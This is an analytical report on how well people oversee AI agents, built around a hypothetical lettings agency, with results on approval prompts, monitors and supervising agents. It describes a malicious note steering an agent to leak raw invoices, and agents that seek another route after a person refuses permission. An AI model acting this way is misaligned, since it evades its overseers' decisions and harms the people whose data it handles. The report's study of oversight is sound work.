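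It is hard to say why these pathologists did so much better than the radiologists. Both groups could see the image, so access to the evidence can't be the reason. The model's low error rate can't be the reason either, because people usually become less watchful when errors are rare. Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong, whereas a working model makes its own mistakes, which may be easier to spot. Those mistakes may also fall on difficult cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, which would not count as harm from the AI.

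*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides weaker evidence, from ordinary practice. In this randomised trial, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, so the physicians were evidently not copying its assessments. But the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, and they may have avoided being misled simply by ignoring its output.

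### Answering an agent's requests

Most of the data on how people supervise agents comes from agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

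To test whether people catch requests they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose.

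Many users turn off some or all permission requests instead of reviewing each one. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

As users gain experience with an agent, they change how they supervise it as well as how much. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run a whole session without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that experienced users did so more than 40% of the time but also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's own summary,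 reposted as CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, describes people who stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. In the terms used earlier, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

This could be a sensible use of attention, since a person who no longer reads 50 harmless requests has more left for the one that looks odd. But a person has to notice a problem before interrupting an agent, so the number of interruptions doesn't show how many problems people missed. One group also showed the opposite trend over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, gu-log reports, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may have been appropriate because the agent had improved.

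### Reviewing an agent's finished work

The same ambiguity affects reviews of completed work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, across 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

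Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who were merely learning to trust good agents would have kept inspecting their code as closely. Their evidence doesn't settle the question, because the agents were updated during the period and may have written better code, which would need fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality. Even the most practised reviewers withheld approval more than half the time, so they weren't rubber-stamping. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same rise in approvals but draws on the same dataset, so it adds little independent support. It also reports a median comment length of 11 words, which is too short for many measures of wording to pick up a change, so careless review may be hard to detect from reviewers' comments.

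In an experiment, the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks supplied with the task did not catch. Participants were told plainly in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they did not have 500 files to get through, as the lettings employee did.

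Reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In the 43 cases where they failed and had rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, they gave a rating of four or five out of five 34 times. A reviewer's sincere assurance that they checked properly is therefore poor evidence that they did. Success also varied with the task, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so we should be wary of quoting any single detection rate for human review.

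### Training and expertise

Regulators ask for trained reviewers, but we can't tell from the Pakistani trial how much AI training helps, because both groups had received it. The trial shows only that incorrect automated outputs can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of training.

Knowing the subject seems to help reviewers more than knowing about AI. In the mammography experiment, experience reduced but did not eliminate the damage from wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found that residents with more training had far lower odds of succumbing to the bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), although only about 20 residents took part. Among the programmers, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made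 no detectable difference. If this pattern holds in lettings, the agency might gain more from an employee who knows how court records handle common names than from a course on how language models work.

### Explanations

Explanations often make a system more convincing without helping reviewers see where it went wrong. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The hiring and lending professionals also had explanations, in the form of a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, but still failed to correct the discriminatory model.

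An explanation can make reviewers more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. When the dermatologists had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one of its sources supported it, compared with 34% if no source seemed to. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with plausible sources may have been harder to reject anyway. An agent that attaches a court entry with Ana's exact name to its conclusion would be giving the employee this kind of apparent support.

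### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a 2000 follow-up to their flight experiment. Making participants answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, but accountability for other things did not have the same benefit, so what a manager measures matters. If the agency holds its employee responsible for sending the invitations by one o'clock, it shouldn't expect fewer mistaken court matches. The professionals who put their company's interests first also suggest that accountability to an employer may not protect an applicant whose interests differ from the employer's.

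### Judging first, and taking longer

Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the output can't anchor on it at the start. The dermatologists did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. None of them saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether they would have given up more if they had. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the trial gives no strong reason to insist on either.

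At the lettings agency, judging first would be impractical for the whole list, since an employee who ranked 500 applicants unaided would not need the agent. It could work for a single finding. For example, the employee might look at Ben's payslips and record whether his income is regular before the software shows the agent's conclusion.

Slower review appears to help. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect after finding it. Time spent without typing is a better clue. It made up 62% of the time in successful tasks and 43% in unsuccessful ones, which fits with reading and thinking. Neither comparison proves that forcing a careless reviewer to wait would make them careful. In the open-source projects, the median time between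 submitting code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as comments declined, but most of that was probably time in a queue. A longer gap between two approvals in the agency's log would be similarly weak evidence that anyone had read the file.

### Feedback

Telling reviewers what they missed may help more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Practice could account for some of that. Participants also seem to have paid closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the agent's code had obviously failed, and 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. This finding is tentative because there were so few cases, and there was no overall difference between silent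 defects before and after a visible failure.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Joint Research Centre's findings to policymakers, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In lettings, most of that data would not exist, because the agency finds out when a tenant it accepted fails to pay but cannot observe how Ana would have behaved in a flat she never viewed. An employee who learned only from these results would hear about every applicant they had wrongly let through, but not about those they had wrongly left at the bottom of the ranking. Unless the agency rechecked some low-ranked files, this feedback could make the employee harsher without making them more accurate.

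### From one output to forty steps

In most of these experiments, one person reviewed one output, usually with the evidence beside it. The lettings employee, by contrast, sees the end of a process in which some conclusions rest on others. The closest evidence comes from three small studies in which people checked an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first let participants use the agent with its normal display, which gave a running account of its plan and actions with summaries and screenshots.

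One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. In three of those cases, the participant did not notice. In another task, the agent logged three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the log.

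In the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter accounts of finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. The full record was still available.

| What participants saw | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% |
| Written answer with linked evidence | 52% | 83% |
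| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The three displays came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows that the agent looked in sensible places, but not whether it read what it found correctly. The lettings agent's plan to read the payslips, search the court records and rank applicants by reliability would also seem reasonable, but a reviewer couldn't tell from that outline that the court entry belongs to another woman.

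In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. An agency that adopted such an interface could reasonably expect its employees to review the agent's work faster, but not more accurately.

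A chain of steps also makes the reviewer depend on the agent to describe its own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must currently either rely on a report that may be inaccurate or go through the record of the agent's actions themselves. Going through the record is laborious, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify. Omission errors are especially likely here. Participants in the web-browsing studies wanted to know what the agent had searched for and failed to find, but an account of completed actions tends to leave this out. The lettings employee would need the same information to learn that the agent never opened Ben's bank statement.

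None of these experiments measured how well a reviewer catches errors in a summary of forty steps in a decision about a person. The researchers could check the answers to the web tasks, but there is no official answer to who should view a flat. The participants were also checking work they had supposedly requested themselves, and might have been more or less careful with a stranger's application.

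A longer chain could conceivably help a reviewer, because it has more places where something could look wrong. One participant said that an early error would immediately make everything after it suspect. Spotting an error might help Ana, if the employee happened to open the court entry and saw the wrong date of birth. Checking for errors would do little for Ben, whose twenty findings might each be accurate. To help him, the employee would have to notice that the findings together were given too much weight.

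## How many steps can be reviewed, and which

The lettings agent takes about 20,000 steps a day, and one employee approves the results in a little over four hours. Simple arithmetic shows how many mistakes might get past that employee, and how many people the agency would need to catch more of them. The error rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose each step has a probability *e* of containing an error, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would therefore make at least one error in about 33% of files that take 40 steps each.

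If a person checks every step and catches 60% of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.4% per step and the share of faulty files falls to about 15%. A person who checks only the finished file has less information and so might catch only 30% of the faulty files. About 23% of all files would then still pass with an error.

| Review | Files that pass with an error | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% (about 166 of 500) | None |
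| Finished file only, 30 seconds each | 23% (about 116) | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Every step, 15 seconds each | 15% (about 74) | 83 hours |

Eighty-three hours of review would fill the working day of more than ten people. Reviewing every step would also defeat the purpose of buying an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one among the features that distinguish agents from other AI systems.

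Checking every step may not be the best use of 83 hours. The same time would allow ten minutes on each finished file, and a reviewer would then need to catch only 55% of the faulty files to do as well as one who checked every step.

The 60% catch rate is close to a result from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven, taking about eight seconds per action.

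But more than a third of the actions in that study should have been refused, whereas the lettings employee would see 99 sound steps for every bad one. When Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in a long session, only 13.6% of its testers refused it. If the employee caught bad steps at that rate, checking all 20,000 steps would reduce the share of faulty files only from 33% to 29%.

Reviewers also reject correct actions. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve each action let through 94.1% of those the task required and refused about 6%. That rate would be far too high for the lettings agency. Sound steps are so much more common there than bad ones that an employee who wrongly changed just six in every thousand sound steps would add as many errors as the review removed.

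### When errors are not independent

With an average error rate of 1% per step, the share of faulty files could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fell in the same few files, to 40%, if no file had more than one. Agents' errors probably tend to cluster because agents reuse their own conclusions. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on agents, warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent produces a plausible but false detail and carries it through later stages of a decision. The false detail can also affect many later decisions if the agent stores it in its memory.

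When errors cluster, fewer files are faulty, but the effect can be harder on the people whose files are. If the agent misreads tax returns, nearly every self-employed applicant has an error in their file, day after day, while the average error rate across all 500 applicants still looks acceptable.

The reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent. Ana's exact name on a court entry makes it convincing to both a language model and a tired employee. The 60% figure is based on the assumption that all errors are equally easy to catch, but the errors reviewers miss will mostly be those that look right.

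Some errors do no lasting harm because the agent repairs them, for example by rereading the payslips before it ranks anyone. If it repaired half of its errors, the share of faulty files would drop from 33% to 18%. But expecting a repair can mislead reviewers. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks. In three attempts at a cooking game, the participant saw that the result was wrong but never found the original mistake, because they had expected the agent to fix it later.

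Many errors also don't affect the outcome, such as misspelling an employer's name. If only four of the forty steps can change who gets a viewing, the chance of an error in at least one of those four is about 4%, or 20 files a day instead of 166. This is a good reason to review those few steps carefully, provided the agency knows which ones they are.

A ranking makes it harder to count the people affected by a mistake. A mistake in a stranger's file can lift that person above Ana, so she may lose a viewing even when her own file is correct.

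Zhou and colleagues turned the basic formula into a method for choosing when to check. They assume that an agent never recovers from a mistake by itself, and weigh the time a check takes against the time someone would otherwise spend finding the mistake, explaining it and waiting for the agent to redo the work. They tested the resulting schedule with 48 people, who finished their tasks 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the schedule.

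The agency could use the schedule to save the user's time, but the model leaves out harm to anyone else. It also assumes that each task has a clearly right answer, and that a person who approves one step has verified all the steps before it. But an employee who approves the morning list has not verified anything about Ana's court record.

### What an override rate conceals

Suppose that reviewers at two lettings agencies each change 2% of files, so both agencies report the same override rate. In Leeds, the agent gets 2% of files wrong and the reviewer catches every error. In Dublin, the agent gets 20% wrong and the reviewer catches only a tenth of those, so 90 of the agency's 500 daily files go out with errors.

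If reviewers only change files that are wrong, the override rate is the share of faulty files multiplied by the share of those that they catch, so neither share can be worked out from the rate alone. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI services, adds that the ability to oversee a system can't be seen in the system's output and declines when the system works well. Outsiders can see only procedure, such as who has the oversight job and what training they had.

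The ICO seems to have recognised part of this problem by 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because always agreeing with an excellent system is not wrong in itself.

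The agency could use test files to tell the two explanations apart. Each morning it could add ten made-up applicants to the list, five with a planted mistake, such as a court entry that has the wrong date of birth. The software would remove all ten before offering any viewings. This would take about five minutes a day.

Early results would be imprecise. If the employee catches 15 of 25 planted mistakes in the first week, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. Catching 60 of 100 after a month would narrow the range to between 50% and 69%. The agency could then estimate the agent's own error rate by dividing the override rate by the catch rate. In Dublin, an override rate of 2% and a catch rate of 10% imply that the agent gets about 20% of files wrong.

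The five faultless test files are as important as the others, because an employee who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake.

Test files show only whether the employee catches the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Ben's case is difficult to turn into a test file because the agency would first have to decide what the right result for him is. It could decide, for instance, that a perfect record of paying rent should outweigh any number of slow replies, and then see whether the employee corrects a ranking that ignores this. Writing the test would force many agencies to make such a decision for the first time.

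A good score would be useful supporting evidence, but it would not prove that the employee looked at a particular applicant's file, which is what the Amsterdam court wanted Uber to show.

### Approval points before irreversible or consequential actions

In the time the morning approval takes, the employee could instead spend 15 seconds on each of 1,000 steps, which is two steps per applicant. The agency therefore has to choose which of the forty steps a person will see.

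The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) recommends approval points before high-impact or irreversible actions, such as sending a message, making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also recommends them for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can sort the steps by blocking anything on a forbidden list, approving low-risk actions automatically and sending the rest to a person. Overly broad categories delay harmless actions, while very detailed ones are hard to maintain.

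The lettings agency would do better to choose which steps to review by their consequences for the applicant. If it chose them by irreversibility, it would review routine emails and miss the court match and the note "income irregular".

There could be enough time for this. Suppose the agent finds a court match for 25 of the day's applicants and irregular income for another 100. Reviewing each finding for two minutes would take 250 minutes, as long as the morning approval takes now.

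Whether the two minutes help depends on what the employee sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

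*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless because the problem arose in an earlier step. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

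They gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
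| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Spelling out the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the difference could be due to chance (an adjusted improvement of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Spelling it out made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with each of the two fuller displays.

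A lettings prompt on this model would show the employee that accepting the court match moves Ana out of the top 60, and would put the two dates of birth side by side. A prompt that read only "Add court record to file?" would be much less useful because it would leave out both.

Setting rules in advance may not save an agency much effort. In Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The group that reviewed every action individually approved 40% of the same actions. The two groups didn't see exactly the same prompts, so the comparison is rough, but writing a rule evidently did not make people stricter when the prompt arrived.

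A sandbox can also reduce prompts by confining an agent to certain files and connections, within which it can act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code's prompts from sandboxing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. More importantly for the applicants, a sandbox protects computers and doesn't stop the agent from ranking Ana last.

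Approval points can also move a problem to another step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a person refuses permission. If the employee rejects the note about irregular income, the agent might ask for an extra reference instead, and the applicant could lose the viewing anyway.

Approval points can meet the ICO's criteria only for applicants whose result depends on a step the employee examined. The other 375 have neither a court match nor irregular income, so their ranking remains solely automated, and Ben could easily be one of them.

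### Holding only the steps that depend on an approval

If the whole agent stops at every approval point, 500 applications will soon be waiting for one employee. The software can instead pause only the steps that rely on the unapproved finding. While the note about Ana's court record awaits approval, the agent can keep reading her references but can't change her priority.

When nobody answers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause rather than proceed. Baum and Laux distinguish an approval, which works as a gate, from a veto, which works as a switch. Their example is a system that gives a person a limited time to object and then acts. At the lettings agency, an hour's silence could mean that the employee agreed with the match or was at lunch.

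To hold the right steps, the software has to track which later results rely on which earlier ones. In Hossain and colleagues' approach, the software records the ancestry of each document the agent creates. It lists everything that went into the document, and keeps sensitive ancestors on the list even when the agent may not have used them. This is prudent, but it would probably hold up much of the work at the lettings agency. Once "income irregular" is in the running record that the language model reads at every turn, everything the model writes afterwards might depend on it.

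Incomplete records make this worse. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the log from their monitor and blocked every action it couldn't assess, their test agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

The steps in other people's files cause a less obvious problem. While Ana's file waits, the agent may invite other applicants and fill all 60 slots before the employee clears her name. The agency could delay all the invitations until noon or reserve some slots. If 25 files are waiting and about one applicant in eight normally gets a viewing, it should reserve at least three.

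Holding steps preserves the employee's ability to change the outcome, which the ICO requires. Without it, a careful review of the court match could come too late to change the outcome. But holding steps is not itself human involvement, and it doesn't help anyone whose file never reaches a person.

### Limits on accumulated effect

Ben needs a safeguard based on the total points lost. The software could add up the points each applicant has lost and stop the agent when the total passes a limit, so that a person reviews all the findings together. Under the scoring used earlier, where applicants start with 100 points and need 90 for a viewing, the agent would have to stop before recording Ben's eleventh adverse finding.

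Limits like this are already common for money. The ICO gives the example of letting an agent make purchases up to a set amount and requiring it to ask permission above that. A limit per purchase would not stop an agent from making fifty small purchases, so the equivalent limit for Ben has to apply to the running total.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that judges each step an agent takes in light of the earlier ones. It compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's original instructions. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that were visible only across several steps, but 16 of 80 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier events. When it could also block actions, one test agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, down from 52, while the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100.

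The monitor's task was easier than the lettings agency's would be, because a user had written down what the agent must not do and each action either broke that instruction or did not. No one has specified how much disadvantage Ben should bear. His losses also come in different units, since one finding loses him a point, a late email loses him two hours and an extra reference takes effort. To add them up, the agency has to decide how many points an hour is worth, and someone has to create a score if the agent doesn't keep one.

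Staff time is a greater obstacle, since 440 applicants miss out every day. If the limit is a single missed viewing, an employee who spends five minutes on each file would need almost 37 hours to review one day's cases. The agency could set the limit higher, or count over a longer period and review anyone who has missed three viewings since the agent stored the same note about them. Counting over a longer period would catch repeated small losses like those of the Uber drivers with a manageable amount of work, but only after the applicant has missed three viewings.

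For the applicants it selects, this arrangement fits the legal criteria better than approval of single steps, because the employee sees the findings together and can still change the result. The employee needs the documents as well as the total. The ICO warns that profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge, and an employee who sees only "20 points lost" has no basis for a challenge. Applicants who stay under the limit get no human involvement.

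### Alerts when someone's chance falls away

An applicant who drops from 12th place to 13th for a flat with 12 viewing slots loses the viewing, even though any running total would show only a very small loss. To catch this, the software would have to estimate each applicant's chance of a viewing and alert an employee when a single step sharply reduces it.

One way to do this is to rerun the ranking without the finding in question. If Ana would have been given a viewing without the court match, the software sends her file to a person. Most applicants are far from the cut-off, so that person might get no more than 30 such files a day, which would take two and a half hours to review at five minutes each.

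Reruns are unreliable if the agent gives different answers to the same question. The AEPD notes that a small variation, such as a delayed response from another service, can lead an agent to take different steps. It recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, so that someone can repeat a decision. Without these records, an alert might reflect only chance.

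Delays are easier to monitor. One of the AEPD's examples of behaviour that should require approval is an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The same rule would work for booking forms. If most applicants receive theirs within two hours and the slots go within five, an alert at four hours would leave an employee one hour to send Ben his form. This is one of the few arrangements that can catch an omission, because the alert goes off even if the agent does nothing.

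If the twenty findings were what kept Ben from getting a viewing, the alerts would not flag him, because removing any one finding would still leave him far short of one. A limit on accumulated effect would flag Ben but not the applicant in 13th place, which is a reason to use both the alerts and the limit.

Under the legal criteria, an employee who examines a file after an alert, before any invitations go out, can be meaningfully involved in that decision. The agency can't count the absence of an alert as involvement in the other decisions, because it reflects the software's assessment that nothing needed attention.

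### Sampling and audit

The agency could study 50 files chosen at random instead of glancing at all 500. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over eight hours. The other 450 decisions would still be solely automated, so the purpose of the sample would be to find faults in the agent.

The chance of finding a fault depends on how common it is. If 5% of files contain the same mistake, a daily sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. For a mistake in 1% of files, the chance is about 39% on any one day and 92% over a five-day week. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the auditor recognises the mistake on seeing it. The agency could raise the chance of finding a mistake by drawing more of its sample from the bottom of the list, where a mistake is more likely to have prevented someone from getting a viewing.

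An audit can also compare waiting times across all 500 applicants, which would reveal the late booking forms that no single file shows. Software can do this at almost no cost.

The timing of an audit determines whether it can help the people whose cases it covers. Baum and Laux treat reviewing a batch before release as delayed control over the decisions in it. A weekly audit after release changes only how the agent treats future applicants. If Friday's audit shows that the agent has been matching court records by name alone, the agency can fix the matching by Monday, but Ana will already have missed out on the flat.

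Baum and Laux also recommend spreading oversight across several roles, with one person watching individual decisions, another looking for patterns and a third checking compliance with the rules. They suggest this for cases where the only available overseer already takes part in the process. The lettings employee is in that position, and is poorly placed to discover that their own approvals are the problem.

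### Supervising agents

A second AI system can check every step without tiring. It reads each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. The ICO thinks organisations may come to rely on such supervisor agents because they might not be able to monitor a growing number of agents themselves. The AEPD also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, along with "circuit breakers" that stop an agent automatically if it gets stuck in a loop or starts opening records in bulk.

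Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14* reports that Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers mostly approved. The check did no worse late in a session than at the start. If a supervising agent caught 89% of the lettings agent's errors, only about 4% of files would pass with a mistake. No arrangement that includes a person comes close to that rate at any price the agency could pay.

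The lettings agency should not expect 89%, though, because "income irregular" is a matter of judgement, whereas a command that would destroy someone's files is obviously dangerous. The two systems may also make the same mistakes, particularly if they run on the same underlying model. Bauer's model of liability allows for this by reducing the chance of proving a failure in proportion to the errors that the system and its checker share. By the same reasoning, a supervising agent that would otherwise catch 60% of errors will catch 30% if it would make half of those errors itself.

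Passing the difficult cases to a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. For a third group in Yan's study, an AI model screened the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. They blocked slightly less overreach than the people who had no model (53.9% against 59.6%), although they had only ten prompts to answer instead of 18.

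A decision supervised only by another AI agent is still solely automated, however well that agent performs, because the legal test requires human involvement. An agency that replaced its employee's 30-second approvals with a good supervising agent might assess its applicants far more accurately. But in Dublin it would lose its only argument, already a weak one, that Article 22 does not apply.

### Who takes the blame

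Suppose Ana discovers the mistaken court match and complains. The agency checks its log and finds the name of the employee who approved the list. At the rates assumed above, that employee approves about 116 faulty files every day, and few people could do much better with 30 seconds per file.

Critics of human oversight argue that overseers take the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing, while the people who chose the system and set the workload avoid it. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or the human supervisor among the threats that arise even from authorised uses of agents.

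The law does not let the agency shift its liability to the employee in this way, because the agency is the controller and answers to the regulator whatever the employee did. The ICO stresses that organisations decide whether to use an agent and how much risk to accept, even if they can't fully control what it does. But the agency's liability only determines who pays the fine. The agency can still discipline the employee and reassure customers that "a member of our team checks every application".

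Some blame may be fair when a reviewer has the documents, the authority and enough time but lets the applicant down by approving a file without opening it. Holding people accountable for accuracy also reduced automation bias in the flight experiments. The objection is strongest against blame that ignores the conditions of the job. Test files would make those conditions hard to ignore, because an agency that knows its employee misses 70% of planted mistakes at 30 seconds per file can hardly treat the next missed mistake as a personal failing.

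Green, whose 2022 critique questioned whether people can oversee algorithms effectively, proposed moving the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public could then review this case, and the body could not go ahead without democratic approval.

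Green was writing about governments. A lettings agency has no electorate, so the duty to justify using the software transfers more easily than the public vote. Before using the agent, the agency would have to explain why software should rank people for homes and show what share of mistaken court matches its employee catches under the planned workload. If the employee caught 30%, that would count against the plan, and managers would be responsible for allowing more time, having the employee review fewer and better-chosen steps, or not using the agent.

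This protection would be incomplete, because the agency would design its own tests and could make them easy. Planted mistakes would also be little help in judging whether it is right to mark someone down for a slow reply. Green's standard could also favour a different reviewer than the legal one does. A conscientious employee with full authority, all the documents and enough time could meet all the ICO's criteria and still catch few mistakes, while the evidence might favour a supervising agent that meets none of them.

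## What the affected person can obtain afterwards

Suppose that Ben lost a viewing because of twenty small findings about him, that this loss is a significant effect, and that the employee rubber-stamped the ranking in 30 seconds. The ranking was then a solely automated decision, which gives Ben rights that he would not have if an employee had really made the decision.

### The four safeguards

Article 22C, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to the UK GDPR, requires the controller to give people information about the decision and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the March consultation draft, gives the fullest account of these duties.

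The information has to concern the particular decision, so a privacy notice that describes the system in general terms is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found. The ICO also wants people to know whether another organisation's data influenced the result, so Ana should be told about any data firm that supplied the court match.

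Making representations means giving one's own view, including anything the system missed. Contesting the decision requires a process for challenging or appealing it. The ICO expects many people to do both, and to ask for human intervention, in a single complaint. The controller must respond without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month.

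The EU version does not list information about the individual decision as a separate safeguard. A person in Dublin gets that information mainly by requesting it under the GDPR's right of access.

The safeguards matter more in the UK because they have largely replaced the ban. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, calls the change a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Ben can argue in Dublin that the agency had no right to automate the ranking at all, but in Leeds he usually can't unless the ranking used sensitive data, so he depends on the safeguards there. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new rules are not retroactive, so the old article still governs decisions made before 5 February 2026.

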